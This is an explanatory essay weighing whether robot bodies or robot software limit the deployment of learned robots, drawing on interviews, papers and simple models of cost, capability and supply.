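# Hardware or Software: What Limits the Deployment of Learned Robots

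## What it means for something to limit robot deployment

A learned robot's movements come from a trained neural network rather than from motion programs that an engineer wrote by hand. Most factory robots are the older, hand-programmed kind. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, says in *What are VLAMs doing to Robotics?* that these robots have worked well for decades on narrow, repetitive tasks in tightly controlled places, but are not very flexible.

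Learned robots could work outside those places, and a few have started to. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable model for controlling robots. Apptronik's Apollo 2, a humanoid (a robot with a head, a torso and two arms), used the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the assembly line needed. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but notes that the trial is a proof of concept and that Google has not disclosed how many attempts it covered or what pace the line required.

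People who accept that result still disagree about what prevents a hundred thousand such robots from doing paid work. Some think the bodies are already good enough and only intelligence is missing. Others expect hands, wear, heat, batteries, price and factory capacity to limit deployment even after the software works. Some researchers reject the choice because they think each side's answer depends on the other's. "Hardware" in this dispute means the robot's body (motors, gears, hands, sensors, structure, battery) and its price, lifetime and supply. "Software" means everything that decides what the body does.

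### From camera image to motor

The software in most learned robots is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Google introduced RT-2, the first model under that name, in July 2023 in *Speaking robot* (Vanhoucke, 2023). *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes its simple control loop in full. Google sent the model an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera. The model returned a string of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", most of which specified where the gripper should go, at what angle, and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task.

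Newer models keep the loop but change the output. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one, from the company Physical Intelligence, in unusual detail. Up to four cameras supply images, including one on each wrist, and sensors in the joints report the arm's current position. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) combines all this with the instruction. A smaller network, the "action expert", then produces a chunk of 50 future movement commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so for them a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before a new chunk, computed from newer images, replaces the rest. At the lowest level, an ordinary controller drives each motor harder the further its joint is from the target.

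The action expert makes its chunks by a method known as flow matching, which starts from random numbers and pushes them towards a sensible movement. *ScaleVLA* (2026), on a model with 552 billion parameters, sets out the arithmetic. In training, take a chunk $A$ that a human demonstrated, random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

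The network receives the mixture and learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction that leads from noise to the demonstration. At run time it starts with pure noise and takes a few steps in the predicted direction (four in ScaleVLA, five in π0.7). Starting from noise is useful because a task usually has several good solutions. A person can approach a cup from the left or from the right, and a network that averaged the two would drive the gripper into the middle of the cup.

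### Demonstrations, fine-tuning and practice

The vision-language model at the core already has a good deal of knowledge from the internet. Lee recounts that RT-2 could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift although no robot data had ever included her. But the internet doesn't contain motor commands, so people have to provide them, mostly by teleoperation. A person controls the robot from a distance, in real time, while a computer records the images and the commands. For RT-2, Google's workers did this more than 130,000 times on 13 robots over 17 months. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) started from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The network learns to reproduce what the operator did in each situation. This is called imitation learning.

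Teleoperation is slow, so companies are looking for substitutes. Dyna Robotics (2026) pre-trained a model on over a million hours of first-person video of people. Ai and colleagues also use clumsy and failed robot attempts, each labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. At run time, they request the top quality score.

A general model is rarely good enough for a particular paid job, so developers fine-tune it, training it further on examples of that job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the routine: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, got its two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of spacers that go into the robot's own assembly. Apptronik's chief executive said the Mercedes-Benz trial took a few weeks of extra training. Google DeepMind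 told The Robot Report that a smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, adapts to an entirely new body with a few hours of data. These are companies' accounts of their own successes, and none includes how long a customer spent before giving up. The days or weeks of work on each job add to the integration cost, the cost of fitting a robot into a workplace, and recur with every new task.

Mistakes are known to compound in robots trained by imitation. A small slip puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations hardly cover, where another slip is more likely. Amin and colleagues address this by having robots practice tasks on their own, while people mark the outcomes and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to estimate how far each moment is from success, and actions that bring success closer than it expected are tagged "good". The main model trains on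 all the actions, good and bad, but at run time is asked for only good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

### Four kinds of hardware limit and four kinds of software limit

"Hardware is the bottleneck" can mean that a robot's body doesn't have the strength, reach, sense of touch, or degrees of freedom in the hand (independent ways it can move) to do a job. For example, Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that robot bodies are stiff and heavy compared with human ones, so a small error near a delicate object does damage unless the robot controls its force.

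Endurance can also limit deployment. A robot's body may be able to make every movement a job requires and still fail at the job because it overheats, runs out of charge or breaks. Engineers measure endurance by the duty cycle, the share of time in which the robot can work, and the mean time between failures, the average working time before a fault stops it.

Hardware can also limit deployment because it costs too much or because too little of it is made. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine said that the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000 and that each arm his company uses now costs about $3,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the fall in price, since the 2014 machine was a whole mobile robot with two arms. The number of robots produced depends on factories and parts. When Patel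 asked whether the world had fewer than 100,000 arms of the kind Levine would want to train on, Levine answered, "I don't know, but probably." Someone can consistently believe that robot bodies are capable enough and that there will be far too few of them for decades.

"Software" is no more precise. It includes fine movement, especially the control of contact. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that vision-language-action models basically learn to move between defined poses. How hard the fingers press is largely a by-product. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, added that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals that good force control needs. This gap is hard to classify as either hardware or software, because a hand without touch sensors records no touch data for a model to learn from.

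Transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training, is a separate issue. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 60–80% on unfamiliar ones. Long tasks are another issue. Many people can spend hours assembling a bed or painting a room, but robots struggle with long jobs that have many parts, according to Understanding AI. Even a five-minute task can be too long. Ai and colleagues report that their robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task it had no robot training for, when simply asked to. A person had to talk it through the stages, and the team then trained a planner on those spoken instructions so that the robot could do the task alone.

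The last software ability is recovery from errors. It is listed separately because it can raise a job's success rate even if the robot's movements don't improve. Suppose a job has 30 steps and the robot gets each one right 98% of the time. The whole job then succeeds with probability $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. If the robot detects and repairs half of its errors, each step is effectively 99% reliable and the job succeeds about 74% of the time. In a real case described by Lee, a robot folding boxes at a chocolate factory picked up two by accident, pulled them apart and put one back.

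### The binding constraint

Economists and engineers call a limit binding if easing it slightly would increase the output while easing the other limits would not. A limit that is not binding is slack. For robots, a crude but serviceable model has three quantities: $J$, the number of jobs that the robot can do; $C$, the number of jobs in which it is cheaper than a person; and $R$, the number of robots available. Deployment is the smallest of the three:

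$$D = \min(J, C, R)$$

With invented numbers for one industry, it behaves like this:

| Situation | Jobs it can do ($J$) | Jobs where it is cheaper ($C$) | Robots available ($R$) | Deployed ($D$) | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | Ability |
| Robots get cheaper | 20,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | Ability |
| Ability improves instead | 60,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 | Cost |
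| Both happen | 60,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 | Ability |
| Ability improves again | 150,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | Supply |

Cheaper robots alone would not increase deployment here, because cost was not the limit at the start. Tripling the robot's abilities raises deployment by a factor of only 2.5, because cost becomes the limit along the way. A forecaster who correctly identified ability as the initial bottleneck would be wrong to assume it remained the bottleneck after that one improvement. Levine expects something similar, and told Patel that today's AI systems do not push the hardware to its limit but better ones will.

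The model assumes that the jobs a robot can do and the jobs where it is cheaper overlap as much as possible. If they are mostly different jobs, deployment is lower than the number of jobs in either group. Two limits can also be equal, in which case easing only one of them does not increase deployment.

A bigger problem for the dispute is that $J$ and $C$ each depend on both hardware and software. What a robot can do depends on its hand as well as its model. Its hourly cost depends on its price, its speed and its intervention rate, which is how often a person must step in. Levine notes that a traditional factory robot needs precise, expensive mechanics because it repeats its motions exactly, whereas a robot that corrects itself by camera can use a cheaper arm. In the third row of the table, such software might raise $C$ from 50,000 to 70,000 while also raising $J$, and deployment would reach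 60,000 without any change in the price of parts.

### Perfect software and perfect bodies

Two thought experiments separate the limits set by hardware from those set by software. In the perfect-software case, software controls today's robot bodies as well as a skilled human could, while their price, lifetime and numbers stay the same. In the perfect-body case, today's software runs on a body as capable, durable and cheap as one could wish. For any job, one can ask how much more robots would do in each case than they do now.

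Teleoperation roughly tests the perfect-software case by putting a human mind in charge of an existing machine. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine that with a human brain behind it, today's hardware is "incredibly capable". He is referring to the hardware's physical capability, not to whether it would last a year or pay for itself.

Ai and colleagues ran a small version of the test. Ten expert operators folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms they had never used for the task, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The company's model, also new to folding shirts with those arms, succeeded 80% of the time, so it did about as well as experts on their first attempts. It is harder to tell whether the hardware caused the remaining failures. The team found the arms ill-suited to very precise grasps, but the operators might also have improved with a week's practice,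 which the perfect-software case would include.

No one can test the perfect-body case because no such body exists, but we can reason about parts of it. A hand with human-like touch would probably add little at first, since a model trained on images and joint positions has never had touch readings to learn from. The hand would become more useful once people had recorded demonstrations with it. The perfect-software and perfect-body cases could also give the same answer. If either improvement alone would let robots do few more jobs, then the remaining jobs need both, and arguing over which one is the bottleneck is not much use.

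The answers also vary with the task. Kuindersma thinks it is an overstatement to say that every useful task requires force control, and sorting brackets, unlike opening a tight bottle, may well not need it. The answers also change over time. Sangbae Kim of MIT recalls that researchers had tried trial-and-error learning on legged robots long before it worked, but with conventional motors the robot broke whenever the software made an error. Springier electric motors removed that limit over the past decade, and progress in walking then came from software.

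Scale may matter most. A pilot needs only a handful of robots, and its sponsor will often pay more than a worker would cost in order to learn something, so $C$ and $R$ matter little and the result depends mainly on $J$. Across a whole industry, the cost of every unit matters. At a billion robots, supply would limit deployment for a long time under almost any assumption about software, because growing from 100,000 suitable arms to a billion takes more than thirteen doublings.

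## The case that bodies are adequate and intelligence is missing

Years before he co-founded Physical Intelligence, which makes software for robots, Sergey Levine said that robots fall short of humans more in intelligence than in hardware. He was a professor at Berkeley in 2020 when Fridman asked him, in the podcast interview *Sergey Levine*, how a state-of-the-art robot differs from a state-of-the-art human. Levine answered that the gap is "actually not that large" if the robot has a human brain, and he had in mind a 2004 video of a home robot tidying a living room under a person's control. He granted that human bodies are sophisticated and resilient, but thought that a bit of money and engineering could almost close the hardware gap. He called the intelligence gap "very wide".

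He added that this gap grows as more unexpected things can happen. In a factory where engineers fix the position of everything, a robot can be faster and stronger than any person, but it struggles in a kitchen. To show what is missing, he imagined giving someone a joystick for an unfamiliar robot arm and telling them their life depends on opening a door with it. They might do badly for a couple of seconds but would then probably manage. The arm doesn't change, so the improvement comes from the person. Levine's practical goal for robotics was a robot that could figure out any task within its physical capability, much as a human teleoperator would figure out how to drive it. That goal takes the robot's physical capability as given, and a hardware pessimist would dispute how much useful work that capability covers.

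Many people who build robots now say that the bodies are good enough and the intelligence is missing. Eric Jang, then head of AI at the humanoid maker 1X, wrote "The hardware is ready" in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024). He thought that robotics and large language models share the same engineering and infrastructure problems, so he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the work people can do) to arrive in robots and in disembodied systems at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that Pathak, of the robot-software company Skild, and an investor agreed on a panel that programming a backflip is a lot easier than getting a robot to climb stairs. A backflip demands more of the motors than stairs do, so a robot that manages only the backflip is strong enough for stairs but can't keep correcting its steps by sight. This example is about legs, though, and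 most manual jobs depend on hands.

Levine and Pathak sell intelligence for robots, and Jang's employer sells the bodies that he called ready, so all three have money at stake. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and does not sell robots, leans the same way. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she leans towards bad brains rather than bad bodies as the reason humanoids are not very useful yet, and she thinks brains were also the bigger bottleneck for self-driving cars. The comparison helps only partly. When self-driving software arrived, manufacturers already built tens of millions of cars a year, mechanics everywhere could repair them, and cars were known to survive ten years of driving. For humanoids, Cotra uses a figure of about 10,000 made per year.

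### What an arm costs

The best-known figure on this side of the dispute is the fall in the price of robot arms. Levine told Patel that he paid $30,000 for each arm when he set up his Berkeley laboratory, and arms now cost about $3,000. The $30,000 arm is a fairer starting point than the $400,000 PR2 robot of 2014. Both arm purchases fall between 2014 and 2025, so the price dropped tenfold in at most eleven years, an average of at least 19% a year. Levine said that the drop has surprised him year after year, and that his company thinks the current arms could be made for a small fraction of $3,000. When Patel asked whether mobile arms would cost hundreds of dollars by the end of the decade, Levine referred the question to a co-founder.

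At $3,000 each, two arms that did as much work as a person paid $30 an hour would repay their purchase price in 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. If such robots turn out to be uneconomic, the price of the arms is unlikely to be the reason. But the $3,000 figure is for a tabletop arm, without legs or a mobile base, and Levine did not say how many hours an arm lasts.

He also doesn't think a useful robot has to copy a person. He compared robots to cars and bulldozers, and described his job as finding the "minimal package" of hardware that a clever controller needs. The number of fingers this requires is an open question.

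Karol Hausman, another of the company's founders, says more bluntly that "we've been always bottlenecked on intelligence" in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. His interviewer, who had seen Tesla's new robot hand, asked whether hardware was only now making some tasks possible, such as peeling and dicing an onion. Hausman agreed that hands have become much better in a few years. But he thought that robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables before if anyone had known how to control them, and that even simple robots do not yet perform at the level of a human operator.

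This reasoning has to be checked task by task. In the shirt-folding test by Ai and colleagues, the company's model already matched operators who were new to the arms, so a better gripper might help there. But Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg describes how their espresso robot pressed the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. The robot became much gentler after the team fed 30 to 50 human corrections back into the model, though an engineer could easily have blamed the arm or a missing force sensor. Springenberg said the same corrections did not improve its box folding, though the method can be repeated for that task.

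### Software that pilots a robot as a person would

A second group of people who hold this view starts from remotely controlled robots and asks what they would be worth if the human pilot cost nothing. One of them, Steve Byrnes, describes himself as a physicist by training and an AGI safety researcher who focuses on brain algorithms. He neither sells nor engineers robots.

In a comment on an article about humanoids in manufacturing, Byrnes argues that the price of an autonomous robot is a poor guide to the price of its body. Robot companies spend heavily on algorithms and have to recover the money from a small number of sales. That spending doesn't recur with each extra machine, so it would shrink to little per robot at high volume. Teleoperated robots carry less of it, and he looked up what they cost. He found two:

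- Ugo, a Japanese home robot, at under $10 a day. He warns that it "might or might not be vaporware".
- The Sarcos Guardian XT, a strong and rugged machine with, as he understands it, dexterous hands. One website put the lease at $5,000 a month, and Sarcos may have discontinued it.

Byrnes would round the second price well down, because he imagines that Sarcos sold very few units and designed them for extreme conditions. Even without rounding, the hourly cost depends heavily on use. $5,000 a month is about $31 an hour over a 160-hour working month, which is not cheap, but about $7 an hour over all 720 hours. His case is therefore much stronger if a robot can work nights and weekends without breaking. He also acknowledges that two products, one perhaps never sold and the other perhaps withdrawn, are a small sample.

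A forum answer, apparently also by Byrnes, predicts what would happen if someone had an algorithm, cheap to run, that could pilot a robot exactly as well as a normal person can pilot the same robot, with the same sensors, common sense and hours of practice. Making and improving such robots would at once become wildly profitable, and billions of them would exist within a few years. The forecast is ambitious, even though it assumes an algorithm no better than a human operator. Going from 100,000 suitable robots to a billion in five years would mean doubling the stock every four and a half months, and evidence from remote control doesn't show whether factories could do that.

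A reader's comment under Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes a stronger assumption about AI. The article argues that even superintelligent AI would be limited by current robot bodies. The commenter replies that after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly produce much better ones, "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics". People become good at using an unfamiliar teleoperated robot after hours of practice rather than years. If the new AIs were not substantially better at it than people, the commenter says, then no true intelligence explosion had happened. The commenter also objects to the idea that such an AI would first have to do research on robot algorithms, since it could control the robots directly.

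That last point seems right, and it removes one reason for delay. But it shows only that AI-controlled robots would do at least as well as remotely controlled ones, and how well those do depends on the machines. The commenter admits to not being an expert on the machines, and cites from memory a video, probably more than ten years old, of a teleoperated robot cleaning a messy house.

### If an AI can do every remote job

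Damon Binder gives the most complete version of the case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He is a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, where he investigates existential risks from biology and advanced AI. He has a doctorate in physics, the field Byrnes also trained in. Neither has an obvious commercial interest in robots, but both work on the dangers of advanced AI, which look more urgent if robots can spread quickly.

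Binder's main premise is that "An AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot." He argues that remote jobs as different as mechanical engineering and animation require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, and that an AI with those skills can operate machinery once someone connects it to motors.

The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a remote job. If teleoperating a robot counts, the premise is true by definition, and the only open question is when such an AI will exist. Binder says that current systems are not close and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. If remote jobs include only work done at a computer, the premise is an empirical claim and could be false, because a mechanical engineer can think about a bracket for ten minutes, while a robot has a fraction of a second to react when a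 bottle slips out of its gripper.

There is now some evidence on the empirical version. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes general language models that control robots as one more tool, like a calculator or a computer. Phillip Isola of MIT recalls that researchers used to give three reasons why this wouldn't work: the models were too slow, had poor spatial intelligence and didn't understand physical cause and effect well enough. He thinks these limits are starting to disappear with models such as Fable and Astra. The models run in the cloud, and nobody has tuned them to a particular robot or added sensors, motors or chips to the robot. This is close to Binder's idea of a general mind operating an existing machine. But Isola reports that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than robots with dedicated software. The delay between commands is long, and reliability may be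 lower. He suspects that these problems can be overcome.

Binder writes that "Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than any human arm for more than fifty years. But they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was expensive. A person could operate them by remote control instead, but that made sense only where nobody could go in person. Binder also notes that amputees farm with split-hook prostheses that are cruder than current robot hands.

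He also doubts that robots will need to do today's tasks the way people do them. Production demands dexterity because people designed it for workers with hands. A robot doesn't need to grip a power tool and pull its trigger, because an engineer can mount the tool on its arm, just as programming agents don't type on keyboards. This is a good reply to the objection that robots can't make certain finger movements. It gives less support to the claim that only software is missing, because someone has to pay for the new tools and layouts, and the idea suits a new factory far better than an old apartment building.

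His figure for cost is memorable. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. In symbols, the payback time in weeks is

$$T = \frac{P}{w\,h\,s}$$

where $P$ is the robot's price, $w$ the hourly wage, $h$ the hours that the robot works each week and $s$ its speed compared with the person's. Binder's example has $h = 168$ and $s = 1$, which gives 5.95 weeks. A robot that works half the hours at half the speed takes four times as long, about 24 weeks, and that would still be an excellent investment if the robot lasted two years. The formula leaves out repairs, computing, supervision and integration cost. Binder's price is also a forecast for production on the scale of the car industry, which he bases on the similarity of the parts. He notes that Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500,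 and that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-size one.

### The shared argument in five premises

Few of these people set out every step, and their claims differ. The combined argument is below, with the evidence that bears on each premise.

1. *Under a practised person's control, today's robot bodies can do a large share of useful manual work.* The evidence has to come from remotely controlled robots, such as the one in Levine's video. Prices are irrelevant here.
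2. *Software will control those bodies about as well as that person does.* Isola's observations, the espresso robot and Binder's reasoning about remote jobs all belong here.
3. *A robot under such control does the work for less than a person costs, after repairs, idle time, computing and installation.* The price of arms, Byrnes's leases and Binder's payback figure support part of this. None of them includes measured repair costs or working lifetimes.
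4. *Where a body can't do a task in its present form, employers can redesign the task cheaply enough.* Binder offers an analogy with programming agents. Costs from redesigned workplaces would be better evidence.
5. *Manufacturers can build and maintain enough robots soon after demand appears.* Levine told Patel that economies are very good at filling demand, and asked how many iphones existed in 2001. Binder points to the parts that robots share with cars.

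The first two premises are enough to support the weak conclusion that today's bodies could do many useful tasks with better software. The strong conclusion, that better software alone would lead to mass deployment, also needs the other three. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the weak conclusion would have a 64% chance and the strong one 33%.

Levine's 2020 remarks and Hausman's claim about grippers support the weak conclusion, while Byrnes and Binder argue for something close to the strong one. A video of a remotely controlled robot folding sheets shows that the body can make the movements. It doesn't show whether the robot could fold sheets every day for a year, or how much the laundry would pay for repairs. Because the video is vivid, it is easy to draw the strong conclusion from evidence that supports only the weak one.

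### What the holders concede

Levine concedes the most about bodies. When Patel asked for the biggest hardware bottleneck, he named reliability and cost, and he said of robots in general, "You probably want your thing to not break all the time." His concern about cost is partly about software, since cheaper robots mean more robots recording training data. Reliability affects the data too, because a broken robot doesn't record any. Physical Intelligence builds a lot of its own equipment and wants a hardware plan alongside its AI plan, which makes sense for a company that thinks intelligence is the bottleneck but not the only thing that matters.

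Hausman also calls reliability the biggest bottleneck to deployment, but he means the model's reliability. A model that fails every other trial cannot be deployed, however sturdy the arm. For now, he would keep robots away from tasks where a failure could be catastrophic, and perhaps out of homes, where privacy, safety and unfamiliar surroundings add difficulty. Even so, his company put a robot into commercial use far sooner than the five years it had expected. Springenberg adds that many applications still have a very long tail of things that can go wrong.

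Binder concedes that some tasks may be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. He also accepts that the factories and machines for full automation do not exist yet, and that the machine tools for building robots are in short supply. If AGI arrived today, he expects robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, far below the billions in the forum answer. At a constant 50 million a year, a billion robots would take twenty years to build, though Binder expects production to keep growing.

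## The case that bodies will limit deployment

People who expect robot bodies to limit deployment disagree with one another almost as much as with Binder. The best known, Rodney Brooks, thinks that today's robot hands can't do most manual work and that the current way of training them won't help. Others worry more about robots overheating, wearing out and falling on people. Shaun Edwards, co-founder and chief technology officer of the parcel-handling robot company Plus One Robotics, argues in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop* (2026) that the technology is mostly ready but costs too much. A fourth claim, which Brooks also makes, is that factories and suppliers can't produce enough robots soon.

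On the day perfect software arrived, wear, price and supply would by definition still limit deployment. The useful question is how many jobs they would block, and for how long.

### Hands and the sense of touch

Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, founded companies including iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Robust.AI makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and Brooks complains that venture capitalists ask why they should fund it when humanoids are about to take over. He competes with humanoid makers for money, so he isn't a neutral judge of them, but he has more experience deploying robots than most of them do. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and Rethink sold thousands of legless humanoids to factories.

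He set out his argument about hands in September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. It starts with the reasoning he thinks humanoid companies follow. Over the past twenty years, networks trained on large amounts of data have transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language. A network should learn dexterity too if a company gathers enough data about people using their hands.

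Brooks answers that none of those networks learned from raw signals. Before a speech system learns anything, engineers typically sample the sound perhaps 16,000 times a second, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the result into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who had to work out what a listener needs to understand a distant speaker. Image systems put the camera's stream of numbers back into a grid, and their first layers detect the same small pattern anywhere in it. Researchers based that design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models learn from text, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. A separate program first cuts the text into word fragments, of which English needs about 50,000 kinds.

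Touch has no such history, and nobody has developed a way to record, store, transmit and replay it. Yet Brooks thinks that human dexterity depends on touch, and he cites as evidence two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized, she fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table and needs about four times as long. Video of people's hands, which Figure and Tesla had both said they would train on, records neither touch nor force, so collecting more of it would not supply the missing data.

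He adds that companies are also trying to learn the wrong thing, a rule that maps sensor readings directly to movements, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go.

Brooks's argument is weakest where it draws a general rule from three past successes. By his own account, language models learn their word fragments, and the numbers that represent them, from text, so engineers chose less of the input there than they did for speech. His claim about video is much stronger, and people who build humanoids and their software largely agree with it. Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that no useful autonomous humanoid will control only the positions of its limbs, and Parada thought that even an internet-sized collection of position data would very likely not be enough. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, Ken Goldberg of Berkeley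 raises a different objection to video, that pictures don't show the detailed motions people perform and that it is hard to get from two dimensions to three.

The match test doesn't fully support Brooks's argument. The woman took four times as long with numb fingertips but still lit the match, so the test is evidence about speed rather than ability. Yet when a reader suggested that a slow robot could still be useful if it worked around the clock, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, and that current approaches would not learn the tasks, "Period." Another reader objected that someone who suddenly loses a sense is a poor model for an algorithm that never had it and can learn from other signals. Brooks didn't object to using other sensors. He said he was criticizing training on ordinary camera video alone, which is a narrower claim than the one in his title.

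Brooks had a better answer for a reader who mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. He replied that she is a law clerk, and that her dexterity is nowhere near what a factory or a hospital ward requires. However good its software is, a robot that relies on cameras can't reach into a bag pocket it can't see into and pull out the right object, as people routinely do.

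Much of this is an argument about data, and better ways of collecting data could answer it. Brooks himself praises an experiment by Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimeters from their own, and controls the robot hand by moving their fingers. Sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record touch, while the person feels resistance at the joints. Figure has since added tactile sensors to the hands of its newer robot, according to a caption in Edwards's article.

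The rest of the argument is about hardware. Brooks thinks robots will need better touch sensing than anyone has built in a laboratory, and that some of it has to be in the skin because the motors can't supply it. He also says no one has made jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and lifetime for industry, which is why the German supplier Schunk sells more than a thousand varieties of simple two-jaw gripper. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter *Second Thoughts*, makes a similar case in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, slightly more than a human hand, but none matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Companies have fitted thousands of tiny touch sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors can't withstand heavy use. Newman also thinks that controlling a hand may be as hard as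 building one. The next obstacles on his list are all software problems: making sense of cluttered scenes, planning, and knowing things like where the supplies are kept.

About half of the claim about hands would hold even if the software were perfect. The objection to video would disappear, because the software could already use the hand skillfully, but the hand would still feel little and wear out. The woman with the matches is a rough guide to how much a skilled person could do with such a hand. Her skill was intact, but she was slow and couldn't do some things. If anything, she was better off than a robot, because she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

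Tedrake disagrees, and told Quanta Magazine that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses". More useful evidence comes from a list of tasks that Brooks himself cited as a challenge. Benjie Holson, then his colleague, had proposed fifteen chores that an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Timothy Lee's publication Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the fifteen within three and a half months. The company's models, as far as it has described them, have no touch input. Its robot needed many demonstrations of each task (176 for turning a sock inside out), succeeded 52% of the time and was usually four to ten times slower than a person. Touch is evidently less necessary than Brooks suggested, although the robot's slowness is roughly what one would expect from the match test.

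Brooks has changed his view little since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept his forecast that dexterous hands will not be generally available before 2030, and he hopes they will be by 2040.

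He is more optimistic about robot hardware in general. In a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, he called the present a golden age for deploying robots, because smartphones have made good cameras cheap and electric scooters have done the same for strong motors and batteries. He also notes that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, and he expects large markets for other specialized grippers. If he is right, hands will limit general-purpose humanoids far more than they limit robots as a whole.

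Some of the harshest critics of humanoids predict that software, not the body, will hold the robots back. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in January 2026 that no humanoid company has any idea how to make its robots smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta that the vision-language-action approach is "doomed to fail".

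### Wear, heat and falls

Some faults appear only after a robot has worked for a long time. Understanding AI describes one at Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit moves containers in warehouses. A few robots that had been in the field for a while began to collapse when they crouched, but worked normally if they stood up again. The company eventually found that a circuit board in the leg was gradually flexing. Crouching pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault took thousands of steps to develop, so a demonstration would not have revealed it.

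Heat is a more ordinary problem, and it doesn't depend on bad control. In one experiment, the motors overheated within ten minutes while a human operator was directing the robot's movements. Overheating also causes falls, because a legged robot needs its motors to stay balanced. For the same reason, Brooks points out, the red emergency button that cuts power to an industrial robot's motors could cause an accident on a balancing robot. Rethink's robots had a milder version of the problem, since a person might have a hand under the robot's arm when the power went off. Its engineers designed a circuit that used the current from the moving motors as a brake, but no one has yet invented an equivalent for legs.

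Brooks also warns people not to judge full-size humanoids by the small ones that they may have stood next to at a trade fair. If every length grows by a factor $s$, mass grows by $s^3$, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy for the same movement. For a fall, his figure is probably too low, because the larger robot also falls from higher up:

$$E = mgh \propto s^3 \cdot s = s^4$$

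Doubling the height then multiplies the energy by sixteen. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size robot when it walks.

Manufacturers can avoid some of this by building lighter machines. 1X has done so, although it still excludes families with young children from the home trials it planned for late 2026. But Brooks says a light robot can't carry much or hold up an elderly person, and care for the elderly is one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoids. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch and carry, and they too say it will remain fiction without robotics safety.

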